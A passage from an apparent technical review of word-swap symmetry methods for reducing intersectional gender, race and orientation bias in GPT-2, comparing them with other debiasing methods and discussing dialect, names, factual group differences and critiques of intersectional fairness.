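The charts cover single axes and intersections, including all three axes together. They show clear differences between groups for the original GPT-2 and smaller ones for both altered models. This is useful evidence on groups such as gay Black women, whom neither Kirk and colleagues nor Magee and colleagues covered. But the text doesn't report the size of any gap, a margin of error or results for a rival debiasing method. It therefore doesn't establish which intersection GPT-2 treats worst, or whether any group is treated worse than the separate effects of the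 three axes would predict.

Baltaji and colleagues do give figures for perplexity. The percentages show the increase over the original model:

| Test text | GPT-2 | Exact averaging | Multi-equitune |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 28.23 | 29.29 (+3.8%) | 29.56 (+4.7%) |
| WikiText-2 | 23.86 | 24.64 (+3.3%) | 24.88 (+4.3%) |

They call these losses negligible. Most of the loss probably comes from the gender swap, since the race and orientation swaps left perplexity almost unchanged in the single-axis experiments. The earlier model with only the strict gender swap scored 29.59 on WikiText-103, slightly worse than this one with all three swaps, but the two studies may have used different word lists or code, so a difference of 0.3 means little. Within this study, multi-equitune did worse than exact averaging on both texts, which fits its weaker pronoun agreement.

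An average over all tokens can hide damage to a few of them. If all the damage on WikiText-103 fell on one token in 20, exact averaging would roughly halve the probability of the correct token there, and multi-equitune would cut it by about 60 percent. A reader would notice, particularly if the affected words were pronouns.

### What equal bars can prove

If the software reuses the same random seeds for every description, an exactly symmetric model should write the same sentences about gay Black women as about straight White men, apart from the listed words. Any remaining gap in regard comes from an error in the code or from the classifier, which may react to the words "gay" or "Black".

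Even when the probabilities are symmetric, the same random draw can select tokens that are not swapped versions of each other. Software often draws a token by laying the probabilities end to end and picking a random point between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, "he" has a probability of 0.50 and "she" 0.10 after "man", and the reverse holds after "woman". If "he" comes first and "she" second, the point 0.55 selects "she" after both prompts, although the swapped version of "she" is "he". The two sentences can diverge from there. This will happen mostly with gender, because pronouns are common and the words "Black" and "gay" rarely appear in short continuations. Generating the sentences for one description and swapping the listed words to produce the others avoids the problem. This is valid only after a direct check that the probabilities are symmetric.

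Reusing the sentences also reduces the amount of independent data, because all eight bars show the same 500 sentences rather than 4,000 different ones. Even when the bars match perfectly, the share of negative sentences has a margin of error of about four percentage points. It would take more sentences to tell whether averaging made GPT-2's text more negative overall.

The regard test can therefore catch some coding errors, reveal classifier bias and give a rough idea of overall negativity. It can't provide independent evidence that the symmetry makes GPT-2 fair, because it uses the same words the method was built to equalize.

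### Tests the method could fail

A harder test would use descriptions that the swaps do not change. The orientation list contains "gay" and "straight" but not "lesbian", and the race list contains "Black" but not "African American". First names can also suggest gender and race without any listed word. *HInter* (2025), an automated testing tool, looks for intersectional bias that tests of single attributes miss. A similar test here could change the gender of a name, then its ethnic association, then both, and check whether changing both has an effect that neither change has alone.

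Pronouns are a likely source of errors. In the strict version, "her" is as likely after "The man sold" as after "The woman sold", because the word is not on the swap list. Multi-equitune also weakens the gender agreement of "he" and "she". Such errors can accumulate in longer texts, where bias is also more likely to return after the first pronoun in the relaxed version.

Quality needs its own test because a model can avoid offensive text by writing nothing useful. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) used 50 open-ended prompts to test a method that teaches language models to counter their own biases. One version of the method cut the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the refusal score rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, and the score for specific content fell from 1.66 to 0.34. A version that relied on training alone left the refusal score at 0.10 but reduced harm only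 to 0.76. GPT-2 isn't trained to refuse requests, but its text could become vaguer in a similar way.

The following checklist covers these risks. The limits are matters of judgement, so researchers should set them before they see the results.

| Test | Procedure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Compare next-token probabilities across single swaps, including in combined descriptions | Equal after undoing the swap, except for rounding |
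| Unlisted identity words | Use words such as "lesbian" and "African American" | The 95% interval for each gap in negative sentences lies within 5 points of zero |
| Names | Replace descriptions with names, using many names per group | Same 5-point limit |
| Pronoun agreement | Count mismatches in sentences about one man or one woman | At most 2 points more than in the original GPT-2 |
| Longer texts | Write 200 tokens and rate the last 50 | Same limits for regard gaps and pronouns |
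| Human ratings | Ask people to choose between original and altered text without knowing which is which | The 95% interval for the altered text's share of choices lies above 45% |

The sample has to be large enough for a good model to pass. If 30 percent of sentences are negative, 500 sentences per description give a margin of 5.7 points, so even a measured gap of zero would fail. With 2,000 sentences per description, the margin is 2.8 points, and a measured gap of up to 2.2 points would pass. The sentences should come from at least 50 prompts, since five are too few to generalize from. With 1,000 pairs for the human ratings, the altered text would pass if people chose it at least 48 percent of the time.

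Exact averaging will pass the first test if the code is correct. The strict version will almost certainly fail on pronouns, and its construction doesn't guarantee that it will pass on names or unlisted words.

### Earlier results for GPT-2

The main comparison of other debiasing methods on GPT-2 predates equi-tuning. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested five methods on the small version, one axis at a time:

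- Counterfactual data augmentation swaps words such as "he" and "she" in a collection of text and trains the model further on the result.
- Dropout also trains the model further, while randomly switching off more of its internal signals than usual.
- INLP trains a simple classifier to recognize gender, for example, from the model's internal numbers, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats the process.
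- SentenceDebias estimates which directions in those numbers correspond to gender and removes them in one step.
- Self-Debias, which Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes only how the software chooses words.

Self-Debias first puts a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" before the prompt. It then finds the tokens that this sentence makes more likely and lowers their probabilities when GPT-2 continues the original prompt. The method needs extra forward passes but no training. It also depends on the added sentence making discriminatory wording more likely in GPT-2's output.

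Meade and colleagues measured bias with StereoSet, a test that gives a model a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical completion. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical completion, and the ideal score is 50. The last column gives perplexity after debiasing for gender.

| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Perplexity |
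|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 62.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 64.0 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.4 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 65.5 |

SentenceDebias has the best stereotype scores and by far the worst perplexity. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50, so a method can improve its score by making the model worse at language. They judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall because it reduced the stereotype score on all three axes with little loss of language ability.

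Exact averaging over three axes raised GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 by 3.3 percent, from 23.9. Meade and colleagues found larger increases for other methods, 5.8 percent for Self-Debias and 17 percent for counterfactual data augmentation, but they used only a tenth of WikiText-2 and started from a perplexity of 30.2. The comparison also somewhat favors the symmetry method, because word swaps leave GPT-2 almost unchanged on passages without demographic words, whereas further training can change its predictions everywhere.

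### Changing the training text

The poor result for counterfactual data augmentation may be partly due to the text that Meade and colleagues used. They trained GPT-2 further on sentences from Wikipedia, but OpenAI had originally trained it on long passages from many websites. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) reports that web text similar to GPT-2's original training data gave better debiasing results than Wikipedia, with passages of 1,024 tokens in both cases.

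*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) addresses the same mismatch. Its method uses a large language model to write fuller context around the swapped sentences and filters out uncertain text. The paper reports less bias and better language modelling across five kinds of model, but covers only gender.

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, replaced word lists with a trained rewriting model. They paid 524 people to help produce 98,583 rewritten passages, in which a person's gender, race or age changes and the rest of the text changes only as needed. The model they trained on these passages handles pronouns better than lists do. Given a sentence about a woman kissing "her friends cheek", one list-based program wrote "him friends cheek", while the rewriting model wrote "his". A similar model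 could repair the pronouns in finished GPT-2 text, but the result would depend on that model's accuracy and biases.

Qian and colleagues then trained a language model from scratch on rewritten text, using 256 graphics processors. The model is a version of RoBERTa, which fills in missing words and doesn't write continuations as GPT-2 does. On HolisticBias, which checks whether a model rates similar sentences about different people as equally likely, the share of comparisons that showed bias changed as follows:

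| Axis | 16 GB of text, original | 16 GB, rewritten | 160 GB, original | 160 GB, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| Race | 27.3% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| Age | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |

The gains were much smaller with the larger collection, and the result for age got worse. With the larger collection, the score for race also got worse on another bias test. Accuracy on ordinary language tasks hardly changed.

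The rewriting model changes one chosen word and whatever must agree with it, so in a single step it can change a Black man to a Black woman, but not a White man to a Black woman. Changing one attribute at a time is enough in principle, if the language model trained on the rewritten text learns both symmetries in texts that mention gender and race together. But training gives only approximate symmetry, and texts that mention both attributes are less common than texts that mention one. Qian and colleagues do not guarantee that their trained model, FairBERTa, is fair, and they warn against assuming that it is because of its name.

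### Effects on other axes

Debiasing one axis can increase bias on another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession. They measured the results with a score that combines StereoSet's stereotype measure with a test of whether the model prefers meaningful sentences to irrelevant ones. The score improved significantly on the targeted axis in 20.6 percent of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of checks on other axes.

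Chand and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concepts inside a model, so removing information about gender also disturbs what the model has learned about religion. Small samples may explain some of the variation, since the religion test has only 78 items. Chand and colleagues did not test for intersectional bias.

Word swaps could also have side effects, since the product group doesn't limit bias by religion, age or disability. A developer should therefore measure bias on some axes outside the swap lists before and after debiasing.

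### Methods tested on intersections

*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) found relatively few attempts to debias language models at intersections. The few that exist show that combining single-axis methods can make bias worse. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) studied word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. It found that removing the sum or average of the gender and race directions left more intersectional bias than doing nothing. The paper's method, which combines the directions nonlinearly, did better and didn't need separate word lists for groups such as Black women.

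Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, directly compared debiasing by separate axes with debiasing by subgroups. Their models classified text and did not write it. One task was to detect hate speech in tweets by authors who differed in gender, age, location and race. For each subgroup, they measured how far the share of hateful tweets that the classifier caught was from the overall share. The table shows these gaps for models that were allowed to lose up to 10 percent of their performance:

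| Method | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 10.2 points | 33.8 points |
| INLP, separate axes | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| INLP, all subgroups | 5.4 | 19.9 |
| Constrained training, separate axes | 3.1 | 27.4 |
| Constrained training, all subgroups | 4.7 | 15.0 |

Constrained training penalizes a model when a group's rate differs too much from the overall rate. Applying it to all subgroups nearly halved the largest gap but increased the average one. Reducing the largest gap is arguably more important for protecting a small minority. In a second task, telling biographies of nurses from those of surgeons, constraints on the separate axes did better on both measures. Subgroup constraints therefore did not reliably improve even fairness to subgroups.

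A more recent method uses prompts. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo for batches of 24 stories about people in each of 25 occupational groups. They counted the characters by gender and ethnicity, asked each model to explain the distribution, and included the explanation in a new request for balanced stories.

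Each ratio divides an intersection's share of the characters by one-eighth, the share it would have if all eight intersections were equally represented, so the target is 1. Llama's ratios ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 with a plain request for balance and from 0.85 to 1.3 with the new method. Claude's range narrowed from 0.5–1.8 to 0.7–1.3, but GPT-4 Turbo's narrowed only from 0.65–2.0 to 0.63–1.8.

The explanations may not have caused the improvement. The plain request asked for balanced "ethnicities and genders", while the new one asked for balanced "genders within each ethnicity" and also included the explanation. The new wording specifies balance at the intersections, so it alone might have produced the improvement. A third request with that wording and no explanation would settle the question. The measure also records only who appears in the stories, not how they are described, so a batch with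 three Black women among its 24 characters would match the target exactly even if it described all of them with contempt.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Tested on intersections? | Retraining? | Guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact averaging | Yes, on GPT-2 | No | Exact for listed words |
| Multi-equitune | Yes, on GPT-2 | No | Exact for listed words |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | Not by Meade and colleagues | Further training | None |
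| Rewritten training text | Not by Qian and colleagues | From scratch | None |
| Self-Debias | Not by Meade and colleagues | No | None |
| INLP for subgroups | Yes, on classifiers | Only the final classifier | None |
| Constrained training for subgroups | Yes, on classifiers | Yes | None for new data |
| Prompting with explanations | Yes, on who appears in stories | No | None |

None of these studies compares a symmetry method with another debiasing method on GPT-2's text about intersectional groups. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) found that steering vectors, which push a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction, reduced bias more than prompting, fine-tuning and Self-Debias. It did not test word swaps.

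The result of such a comparison could depend on the benchmark. A StereoSet item might test whether a model gives "gentle" or "strong" the higher probability in a sentence about a woman. A symmetric model that gives "gentle" the higher probability for both women and men would still count as stereotyping the woman, unless the test also included the same item about a man. CrowS-Pairs, which Meade and colleagues also used, compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences about different groups. If the sentences differ only by listed swaps, a symmetric model gives them equal probabilities, so its score depends on how ties are counted.

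A fairer comparison would run each method on the same prompts, covering all eight intersections and the simpler descriptions, and apply the checklist above to the results. ComFair, the benchmark from *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, could supply more material, since it allows arbitrary combinations of attributes and includes text continuation. Self-Debias could use one warning sentence per axis or one that names the intersection, and data augmentation could swap several axes at once. The comparison should also include the single random swap described earlier, which gives the same guarantee for listed words with one forward pass per token. The averaging methods would therefore have to produce better text to justify their extra computation.

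## What the guarantee leaves out

Exact averaging, multi-equitune and the single random swap relate two texts only if swapping listed words turns one into the other, so the race swap does not protect a prompt that reveals someone's race only through dialect. The lists also contain words with other meanings, and some questions have different correct answers for different people.

### Words with other meanings

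The race swap turns "the White House" into "the Black House". The orientation swap turns "a straight line" into "a gay line" and "three straight wins" into "three gay wins".

The output suffers as well. "The president flew back to the" contains no listed word, so the strict version has to make "White" and "Black" equally likely to come next. These invented probabilities show the effect:

| Continuation | GPT-2 | After averaging |
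|---|---|---|
| "White" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "Black" | 0 | 0.20 |
| "House", once the text has "White" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "House", once the text has "Black" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "White House" | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| "Black House" | 0 | 0.10 |

Perplexity barely reflects this damage. On WikiText-2, it was 23.85 both before and after Basu and colleagues applied the race swap. Averaging probabilities over the original text and its swapped version can at most halve the correct token's probability, because the original keeps half the weight. Halving the probability adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to that token's loss, but perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. Rounding could hide a rise of up to 0.01 in perplexity, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.0004 in average loss. About 60 tokens in every 100,000 could therefore lose half their probability without changing the published figure. If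 the software averages logits instead, a single token can lose much more than half its probability, but a few such tokens would still barely change the average loss.

Capitalization and spacing also cause problems, because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter, and with and without a space before it. The published race list gives only the capitalized forms. This leaves "black coffee" unchanged, but it also misses "the black woman", the usual spelling in American newspapers when OpenAI trained GPT-2. In 2020 the Associated Press began to capitalize "Black" but kept "white" in lower case. A reversible swap can pair each word with only one other, but "Black" would have to be paired with "white" in that style and with "White" in the test prompts.

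Terms made up of several tokens are harder still. "African American" takes at least two tokens and "non-binary" at least three. Replacing such a term in a prompt is easy, but in the output the software swaps the probabilities of single tokens. Pairing "African" with "White" would also turn "African elephant" into "White elephant", because the software draws "African" before it draws the next word.

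The best reply is to use a program that determines from the whole sentence whether a word describes a person. The rewriting model by Qian and colleagues similarly uses context to choose between "his" and "him". Such a program needs finished text, so it suits the single random swap better than token-by-token averaging.

The program also has to make the same decision about whether to swap a phrase in both versions of a text. If it protected "White House" but not "Black House", the swap would turn "Black House" into "White House", and a second swap would not change it back. With consistent decisions, the symmetry is exact, but only for the words that the program recognizes as describing people. If it overlooked "White" in "two White applicants", the swap would leave that word unchanged.

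### Identities missing from the lists

The orientation list has no word for bisexual people, but a cyclic shift of "gay", "straight" and "bisexual" would include them. With three genders, four races and three orientations, exact averaging would take 36 forward passes per token instead of eight, and multi-equitune ten instead of six. This is affordable for GPT-2, but the words have to correspond:

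| Missing identity or term | Can a longer list add it? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, Hispanic | Yes | Other meanings and spellings |
| Bisexual | Yes | Related words, such as "husband", need separate treatment |
| Non-binary | Partly | "They" and "parent" also have general uses |
| Multiracial | Partly | Many texts describe a mixed background without using the word |
| Transgender woman | Not by exchanging single tokens | The usual counterpart is simply "woman" |
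| Lesbian | Not on one axis | The word names a gender and an orientation at once |

Longer word lists alone aren't enough to handle the non-binary case. A three-way gender list would naturally include "he", "she" and "they". Suppose GPT-2 gives "they" a probability of 0.50 after "The students said that", and "he" and "she" 0.01 each. The prompt contains no listed word, so the averaged model would give each pronoun about 0.17. It would then refer to the students as "he" or "she" twice as often as "they". There is a similar problem with adding "parent", the obvious third word, to "father" and "mother", because it usually means either of them.

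Adding "multiracial" to the race list would connect "the multiracial woman" to "the Black woman", but not every description uses that word. If a text says a woman has a Black father and a White mother, the two-way swap gives her a White father and a Black mother. She still has one parent of each race. No swap turns her into a woman with two Black parents, so the model may treat the two women differently.

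A swap on finished text could handle "transgender woman" by adding "transgender" where it is missing and removing it where it is present. This swap is reversible, since doing it twice restores the original. But exact symmetry would then make "a transgender woman" as likely as "a woman" in any story that doesn't specify whether she is transgender, which few users would want.

"Lesbian" would have to become "gay man" under the gender swap and "straight woman" under the orientation swap. The software could first replace it with "gay woman", and the ordinary swap lists would then work. But this treats "lesbian" and "gay woman" as synonyms, and GPT-2 may have learned different associations for them.

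Tests can include identities that the swaps can't. Shafiei and colleagues compared men, women and non-binary people in their moral dilemmas. They measured how often information about a person's identity moved a model towards the option that benefited that person, minus how often it moved the model away. With explicit labels, the average over 13 models was 3.1 percentage points in favour of non-binary people, 2.8 for women and 0.5 for men. When the models had to infer the identity from a puzzle, all three averages were slightly negative.

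### Names and dialect

Even a perfect list of identity words has no effect on a text that contains none of them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied this case with tweets in African American English and standardized American English. They tested 12 versions of five language models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. Their prompts, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", never mentioned race.

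In one setting, each of 2,019 African American English tweets had a translation into standardized English, so that the meaning stayed the same. For an adjective x, Hofmann and colleagues calculated

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log[ P(x | African American English tweet i) / P(x | its translation) ]

A positive value means the model associates the adjective more strongly with African American English. GPT-2's strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were among the five most common stereotypes of African Americans in surveys of Americans from 1933 and 1951.

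Hofmann and colleagues also had the models judge imaginary defendants from a single tweet. The models convicted 68.7 percent of those who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standardized English. In a separate experiment about murderers, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7 percent of those who used African American English and 22.8 percent of those who used standardized English. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so these figures don't predict how a model would judge a real case, but they show that dialect can affect a decision. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing didn't adequately explain the results.

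Training with human feedback improved the models' associations with the word "Black" but not with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with GPT-3.5, which did, and scored their strongest associations from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The score rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the race. For dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be due to chance.

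Equi-tuning leaves this bias unchanged. If a tweet contains no listed words, its swapped copy is the same tweet, so averaging changes neither the probability of "lazy" nor q(x). Charts could therefore show equal regard for "the Black woman" and "the White woman" even though the same model still ranks people by their dialect.

The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested date from 2019 to 2023, but later studies have found dialect bias too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bui and colleagues showing that models attach more negative traits to some German dialects than to standard German. In the paper's own experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models saw each tweet either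 alone or next to its counterpart, and the bias was larger when they saw both together. This is worrying for hiring because an employer may ask a model to rank applicants.

Kondapally and colleagues also found more bias when the prompt named the dialect, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, since Hofmann and colleagues named the race instead. Developers may have trained models to be more careful with the word "Black" than with "African American Vernacular English".

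One reply is to treat dialect as another axis. A word list can't swap one dialect for another, because they differ in grammar. An exact swap must also be reversible, and several sentences in one dialect may have the same translation in the other. The closest substitute is to train on paired texts. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give both tweets in a pair the score that the standardized version originally received. This also avoids levelling down, since standardized tweets keep their old scores.

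The training reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it rated them side by side. The paper is also unclear about which traits improved. Its introduction and a figure caption each list five traits, and only sophistication is on both lists.

Names raise a similar problem. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models complete sentences by choosing between two first names. In 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, White and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest. The preferences also depended heavily on the sentence. Names may matter less for GPT-2, since Kirk and colleagues found that they hardly affected the jobs it gave people.

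Names, unlike dialect, can go on the swap lists. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of two genders and four races. These could be arranged in 40 rows of eight, with one name per combination. A gender swap and a cyclic race shift, repeated as needed, would then turn any name in a row into any other. A gender axis and a four-way race axis already need these operations, so including the names would add no forward passes.

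The names in a row should also match in age and popularity, because findings by Bhetwal and colleagues suggest that both affect models' behaviour. Many names consist of several tokens, which is another reason to swap names in finished text. The swap would have to exclude the names of real people, so that a biography of George Washington does not become a biography of someone else. A list of 320 names still omits most names.

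These gaps are more serious for current models than for GPT-2, because current models often behave best when the prompt states a person's identity. In a further control, Shafiei and colleagues tested whether their result came from the missing label or from the effort of solving a puzzle. The missing label explained the shift in the leading models, while the reasoning effort explained most of it in smaller open models. A guarantee that covers only explicit labels would therefore protect people mainly in cases where the leading models already do relatively well.

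### When different answers are correct

Exact symmetry can also make a model less accurate. Suppose GPT-2 gives "cervical" a probability of 0.30 after "The woman went for a screening for", and almost zero after the same prompt about a man. The averaged model gives it about 0.15 in both cases.

Averaging causes a problem specific to sexual orientation, because the words "gay" and "straight" indicate a person's likely partners. The orientation list doesn't change "husband" or "wife", so after averaging, the model is as likely to write that a straight man lives with a husband as that a gay man does.

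Adding the pair "husband" and "wife" to the orientation list would solve this, even if the gender list already includes it. The gender swap then turns a gay man with a husband into a gay woman with a wife, and the orientation swap turns him into a straight man with a wife. Applying both gives a straight woman with a husband, because the two exchanges of "husband" and "wife" cancel out. The order of the swaps doesn't matter because the lists share a whole pair, rather than only one word as they did with "lesbian" and "gay".

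But the repair has a side effect on prompts that don't mention orientation. The orientation swap leaves "The man lives with his" unchanged, so the model has to make "husband" and "wife" equally likely as the next word. Half of the married men in its stories would then have husbands unless the text said otherwise.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups. For example, the American military draft applies to men and not to women, and calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more damage than calling a girl one. Their benchmark tests questions of fact, like the first example, separately from value judgements, like the second. It has eight scenarios and 16,000 questions, including some where a model should distinguish between groups and some where it should not. They tested ten models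 and concluded that the ability to make justified distinctions is separate from what ordinary bias tests measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias can harm it.

An exactly symmetric model cannot express factual differences between the groups on its lists. Suppose only men can be drafted, and someone asks whether a man could be drafted and then whether a woman could. The model must answer "yes" with the same probability p both times. It is right with probability p about the man and 1 − p about the woman, so its average accuracy is always 50 percent. Asking "Who could be drafted, the man or the woman?" doesn't help, because the model can favour one of them only by position, and its accuracy still averages 50 percent when the question is asked in both orders.

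The relaxed version exempts general words from the symmetry, and this can provide the needed exceptions when a word itself conveys a factual difference between groups. Exempting "cervical", "prostate" and "pregnant" restores GPT-2's original probabilities for those words and removes little protection elsewhere. This doesn't work for the draft question, whose answer is "yes" or "no", because exempting those two words would also remove the protection from "Should we hire this woman?" The exception has to depend on the question, so a list of exempt words isn't enough.

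A developer could instead turn off the averaging for medical and legal questions, as long as the same rule covers both versions of each question. This brings back GPT-2's own answer, which may be wrong or biased. The symmetry is much easier to justify in the tests Basu and colleagues ran than in a system that answers questions about law or medicine. Their test sentences were about unnamed people, such as "The gay man was known for", so there were no facts about the person for the model to get wrong.

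### Power and history

Some critics would object even if the lists were complete and the exceptions well chosen. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, criticizes the common view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if its outcomes are about equally likely for every combination of attributes. Kong's main objection is that this view considers how categories such as race and gender intersect, when intersectionality is chiefly about how racism and sexism do. Applied to GPT-2, the argument has these steps:

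1. Intersectionality concerns the ways in which systems such as racism and sexism combine to put people at a disadvantage.
2. These systems work through hiring, housing, schools and courts, as well as through what people write about one another.
3. A model can give equal outputs for every combination of attributes while these systems continue unchanged, and it may even help them operate.
4. Equal outputs are therefore not enough for intersectional fairness.

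The General Motors case supports the third step. The layoff rule was symmetric, because changing "Black woman" to "White man" in a worker's file, with the same date of hire, would have made no difference. But the hire dates reflected earlier discrimination. In the same way, a symmetric language model that screens applicants by years of experience would pass on the effects of whatever kept some of them from gaining it.

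Kong also argues that, under the common view, one must either keep dividing the protected groups into smaller ones without end or stop at an arbitrary point. The symmetry method divides groups only as far as its word lists do.

*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how 30 papers on AI fairness use the idea of intersectionality. Ovalle and colleagues found that researchers overwhelmingly reduce it to improving fairness scores for demographic subgroups. The papers tended to leave out social context, and those that mentioned power mostly discussed it only within the development of AI systems. Baltaji and colleagues cite this review to support their statement that fairness on separate axes does not guarantee fairness at intersections. They do not discuss the review's criticism of the field, which also applies to their own method.

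The best reply is that equal outputs can be worth having even if they are insufficient for justice. GPT-2 gave "prostitute" as a common job for Black women, and a model that no longer singles them out in this way does less to spread the stereotype. People can agree on that without agreeing on a theory of oppression. The requirement of equal outputs is also precise enough to test, which is less clearly true of a demand that a model help reduce racism.

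The reply works only if developers keep their claims equally narrow. Baltaji and colleagues partly do this by saying that their algorithm provides intersectional fairness "in a group-theoretic sense". A company that shortened this to "intersectionally fair" would promise much more than the mathematics supports. A buyer might then skip checks on how the system affects Black women in practice.

The critique also raises the question of who decides what counts as equal. Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that people construct the word lists and should do so responsibly if the method is used publicly. That could mean asking bisexual, non-binary and multiracial people which words describe them and which differences a model should preserve. The people consulted would improve the lists, but they might also conclude that swapping words is the wrong tool for a particular use.
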